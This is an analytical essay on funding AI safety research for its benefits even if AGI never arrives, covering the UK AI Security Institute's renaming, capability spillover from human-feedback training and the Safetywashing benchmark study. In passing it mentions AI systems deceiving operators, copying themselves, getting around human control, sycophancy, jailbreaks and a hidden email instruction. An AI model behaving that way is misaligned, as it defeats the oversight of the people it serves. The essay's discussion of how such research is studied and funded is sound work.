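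The amount of private research spending that public money adds depends on how much each side already spends. In a hypothetical industry with $100 million of public research and $300 million of private research, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $15 million to $18 million. The companies could have spent that money on something else, so the cost of the added private research should be set against its benefits.

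This is good evidence against the idea that public money always replaces private money. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly credits America's public medical research with increasing patents without displacing private investment. But the average for defence may not hold for AI safety. In an article for the London School of Economics, the economists behind the defence study explain that public money can displace private research when research inputs are scarce. Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, so a large new grant may mostly pay to hire people away from company laboratories. In an article for the economics website VoxEU, the economists also mention critics who think that military secrecy keeps civilian firms from benefiting. Secrecy could also limit the benefits of AI safety research, since companies and governments keep many test results to themselves.

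Suppose companies were already making their products more reliable, and they respond to the $100 million project by cutting enough of that work to offset 60 percent of the project's co-benefits. The additional co-benefits fall from $40 million to $16 million, and the p required to match the $150 million alternative rises from 11 to 13.4 percent. If the companies also cut their work on AGI, so that only 40 percent of the direct benefit is additional, the required p is 33.5 percent. A donor can lower this risk by funding work that no company plans to do, but will then have to show more carefully that the work is useful without AGI.

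## Safety work with few co-benefits or harmful side effects

A donor who gives no weight to AGI might pay for better protection against hackers but would have no use for a proof about supervising machines far more capable than people. Both are AI safety work, so co-benefits can justify funding some safety work without justifying all of it. Some safety methods also make AI systems more useful to customers, which may bring AGI sooner, and a funder who fears AGI has to count that as a harm.

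### Which kinds of work help without AGI

| Kind of work | Value without AGI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, or making models resist trick inputs | High | An email assistant ignores a hidden instruction to forward private files |
| Security of models and agents | High | A bank limits what its AI agents can reach |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Depends on the ability tested and on who acts on the result | A persuasion test warns a consumer agency about fraud |
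| Interpretability | Possible, if the methods become reliable | A hospital checks what a diagnostic model is looking at |
| Theory about systems far more capable than people | Almost none | A proof that a weak judge can spot a lie by a much stronger AI system |

Robustness and security do well because criminals already exploit the weaknesses that this work removes.

The co-benefits of evaluations vary more. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Criminals could use such a model as a computer worm, so the results are useful even without AGI. The institute also studies which future abilities would defeat particular methods of controlling AI, but that work has little value if those abilities never appear.

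Interpretability research may or may not produce co-benefits. If researchers could reliably see how a model reaches its answers, a hospital could check whether a model that diagnoses pneumonia relies on the lungs or on marks left by a particular scanner. Donors who fund this research are paying for a chance of that benefit.

Theoretical alignment research has the weakest claim to co-benefits. The alignment team at UK AISI writes that no known technical method for reducing the risk is reliable past AGI. The team plans to sketch arguments that a system is safe, find the gaps and turn them into well-defined problems for existing academic fields. If AGI never arrives, nobody will need the finished safety arguments. The mathematics might find another use, as number theory did in encryption, but donors can't rely on that.

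The field's categories don't separate these cases, so a funder has to judge individual projects. For example, the earlier edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) puts the monitoring of AI systems and research on societal resilience under the same heading, "control".

A programme's total co-benefits can hide differences between its parts. Suppose a foundation spends $30 million on security (which brings $35 million of co-benefits), $30 million on interpretability (which brings $5 million) and $40 million on theory (which brings none). The $100 million programme has $40 million of co-benefits, but only the security work brings more than it costs. A donor who gives AGI no weight should not fund the other $70 million.

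### When funders choose by co-benefits

A funder that defends its budget by citing co-benefits will be tempted to choose projects for their co-benefits too. Suppose it has $10 million and is choosing between two projects. A theory project would have no co-benefits, but would bring a direct benefit of $400 million if AGI arrives while the work still matters. A security tool would bring a direct benefit of $50 million and co-benefits of $8 million.

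The tool has greater co-benefits than the theory project. But a funder who puts the probability of AGI arriving in time at 10 percent should value the theory project at $40 million and the tool at $13 million. The theory project is worth its price at any probability above 2.5 percent, and the tool only above 4 percent, so every funder who should buy either one should prefer the theory project. With some other numbers, the tool would be the better choice, but a funder who looks only at co-benefits could not tell the two cases apart.

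Funders may be more tempted to favor work with co-benefits when its results are visible. A security team can report how many flaws it repaired this year, while a theorist may have nothing to show for five years. Researchers also adapt to what funders want. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warns that applicants may describe ordinary work on AI capabilities as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. Applicants could exaggerate co-benefits for the same reason.

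Funders who focus on visible flaws may also pay for work on problems that would soon have disappeared anyway. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the study, advises researchers to focus on safety problems that larger models don't solve. If next year's model will make half as many factual errors without any help from safety researchers, a grant to achieve the same reduction now adds only about a year of benefit.

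Still, the preference for visible results has an advantage. People who repair software learn within weeks whether a repair worked, but an error in a theory about superhuman systems can go unnoticed for much longer. Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning safety research, because plausible verbal arguments were poor at predicting what safety tests measure. That is a good reason to test theories wherever possible, but it doesn't show that theory is useless for problems that only appear in systems nobody has built yet.

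### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Britain's institute offers a test of whether an emphasis on present dangers pushes out work on AGI. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It planned to test AI systems in four areas:

- abilities that could help criminals or people seeking weapons;
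- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy;
- weaknesses in the systems' safeguards;
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasised weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject from its original plan.

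The trade press treated the change as a major narrowing of the institute's mandate. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure from the original mandate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, the institute would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats.

The research programme has changed less. The AI Security Institute lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Its work on autonomous systems covers whether models can get around human control and whether they tend to try. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, its Alignment Project funds research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems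 that don't try. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) announced the fund's first 60 projects.

So the institute dropped research on bias, which would be useful whether or not AGI arrives, and kept research on alignment, some of which has hardly any co-benefits. Choosing by co-benefits would have led to almost the opposite decision. Ministers seem to have chosen by importance to national security, and bias didn't qualify. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government as a whole may therefore have lost less than the institute did.

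Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a different concern in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). She warned that closer ties with defence could lead to superficial checks that approve AI systems before they are ready. She also wanted evaluation to be independent of industry partnerships. On the day it renamed the UK institute, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The partnership is a reason for concern about independence, but it isn't evidence that the tests became weaker.

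Supporters can argue that ministers of any party would fund an institute with "security" in its name. The budget gives this only limited support. UKAuthority's *UK Government plans to set up AI Safety Institute* mentions £100 million for a government AI taskforce, the nearest figure from before the institute existed, but a lump sum can't be compared directly with an annual budget. Eight months after the renaming, DSIT planned slightly less money for each future year than for 2025/26.

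The large increase came in October 2026, when HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If that covers three years, it would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. The breaches during tests were public by then. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

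These events probably contributed more to the budget increase than the name did. The name may still have helped, since an institute for "security" was an obvious place to send money after a wave of hacking. The trade association techUK had also asked for the increase, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

The same package gave £295 million to a biosecurity initiative, a cyber defence programme and a centre for finding software flaws. Most of the new security money went to defences against particular threats rather than to the institute. That may be sensible, because spending aimed directly at a problem is often the cheaper way to solve it. But it means the institute's larger budget doesn't show that concern about present threats leads to much funding for AGI research.

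### Capability spillover

Capability spillover occurs when safety work makes AI systems more powerful or speeds up their development. It happens because customers want much of what safety researchers want. An AI agent that follows instructions and rarely makes mistakes is less dangerous and easier to sell, and the income from sales pays for more powerful models.

Training from human feedback is the best-known example. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could teach an AI system a task by repeatedly choosing the better of two attempts. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns to make attempts that this model rates highly. This helps with safety because people often can't write down exactly what they want, and a badly specified goal can lead to harmful behaviour.

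Training with human feedback also made language models much easier to use. Without it, a model tends to continue the text it is given and may answer a question with more questions. OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, and the product's success after its release in late 2022 drew a great deal of money into the industry.

Some critics conclude that safety researchers helped start the race they feared. Defenders reply that companies wanted useful chatbots anyway and would have found another method, perhaps one that produced equally capable but worse-behaved models. How much harm the research did depends on what would have happened without it. If companies would have developed the same method a year later, the research sped up its development by a year and isn't to blame for the whole boom.

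Spillover into AI capabilities is a problem for the co-benefits argument because the projects that appeal most to donors who expect no AGI may worry donors who fear it. Donors who fear AGI may see a more reliable assistant, for example, as partly a loss. DNA screening and repairs to hospital software mostly avoid this conflict because they don't make any AI model more capable.

### What "Safetywashing" measured

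Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for presenting progress in AI capabilities as progress in safety. To find out which safety tests make this easy, they examined 26 chat models in three steps:

1. They collected the models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They combined the 12 scores into a single capabilities score, using the weighting that best separates the models. This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results.
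3. They ranked the models by that number and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means that the models come in the same order, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

Their results differed widely from test to test:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
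| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
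| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The first four safety tests correlated more strongly than that with the capabilities score, so they probably measure much the same thing as the ability tests. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for around half of the safety tests they examined. A company could raise its scores on those just by training a larger model.

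Whether a test has this flaw can depend on its formula. Suppose one model gives every answer with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, while another gives every answer with 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, since their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) for the first model and 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 percent for a measure that leaves out the accuracy term.

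The study also shows that "robustness" is too broad a label. Scores on older tests, which use difficult or altered sentences, had correlations of 46 to 82 percent with capabilities, while scores on all three sets of jailbreaks had negative correlations. A donor who wants to fund robustness research that will still be needed when the next model comes out should therefore look at work on jailbreaks first.

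However, Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models score better on safety tests, not whether safety research makes models more capable. Companies that train larger models may also spend more on safety training, which could explain part of the correlation. The researchers left out interpretability, which had no well-established tests, and the models they studied are far weaker than those of 2026.

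The correlations also don't fully support its criticism of research on supervision. A researcher might use QuALITY's questions to test whether a person who hasn't read a text can answer correctly with an AI system's help. That experiment measures how well the person does, so it isn't discredited when stronger models answer the questions better.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a related complaint from the perspective of traditional safety engineering. They argue that the AI field has confused "safety" with "alignment" or "capabilities", and that this helps companies promote military uses of AI without meeting established standards. Engineers compare the risk from a nuclear power station with an agreed limit. One early proposal set the upper limit at 100 deaths a year per million people. AI has no such limit, so a better score on a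 safety test can't show that a model is safe enough. This argument is about standards and offers no new measurement, but it applies even to the tests that passed Ren and colleagues' check.

### Whether some acceleration is worth it

Safety researchers can accept that their work speeds up AI and still defend it, because making AGI much safer may justify a slightly earlier arrival. Suppose each month of preparation lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. Losing two months of preparation then raises the risk by 0.1 points, so a method that brings AGI forward by two months is worth having if it lowers the risk by more than that.

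Some people doubt that acceleration is harmful. If AGI arrives later, companies may have built up so much computing power that the first AGI could use it to advance very suddenly. Others think that every extra month before AGI helps because governments are slow to prepare.

Three kinds of evidence would help decide whether a particular method is worth its spillover:

- **The effect on the model.** Researchers can train two versions of the same model, one with the method and one without it, and test both for safety and for general ability. Huang and colleagues did this with the public's constitution and Anthropic's.
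- **The effect on timing.** An investigator could look at how soon companies without large safety teams developed the same method, which would indicate how much the safety researchers speeded it up.
- **The effect on investment.** Sales figures from before and after companies adopted the method could show whether it brought in much new money, though other improvements usually arrive at the same time.

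The hardest number to find is how much an extra month improves safety. Without it, nobody can calculate how large a safety gain must be to make up for a given amount of acceleration. A funder can still prefer methods that make a model safer without making it more capable, and ask applicants to report their work's effects on both safety and capability.

### Being honest about the reason

Suppose a foundation funds research on containing AI agents because it fears losing control of AGI, but tells a group of hospitals that the research will protect patients' records. The claim may be true and still mislead the hospitals. They will probably assume that the foundation chooses the projects that protect records best and will keep paying as long as the records are at risk. Neither is likely if protecting records is only a side benefit.

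A funder can check for this by asking whether the listener would decide differently after hearing the real reason. A hospital that only wants a free tool may not care why somebody made it, but a hospital that plans to cut its own security budget because it expects years of support needs to know the reason.

People can support the same policy for different reasons without deceiving anyone. DNA screening, for example, has support from politicians concerned about national security, companies that want fair competition and people who fear AI, and it works the same way for all of them.

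Such an alliance becomes difficult when the allies' different reasons for supporting the work affect how they want it done. Someone who wants to stop fraud would like testers to publish what they learn about AI persuasion as widely as possible, while someone who fears AGI might want to keep part of it secret in case it helps developers build more manipulative systems. They can't settle this disagreement unless both say what they are worried about.

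Public bodies have a stronger duty to be candid than private donors because taxpayers can't withdraw their money. Britain's record on this is mixed. The press release about the renaming didn't mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle told the parliamentary committee chair that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute also describes its alignment research on its website. The fuller explanation was therefore public, but people who read only the announcement would have thought that the institute focused on criminals and hostile states.

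A programme can lose support by being open about its concern with AGI, which still sounds far-fetched to many people. Campaigners don't have to list every motive in every conversation. But a programme that wins its budget by promising to reduce fraud will eventually have to show that it has. If its staff spent the money on research into supervising superhuman systems, they won't be able to show this, even if the research is excellent.
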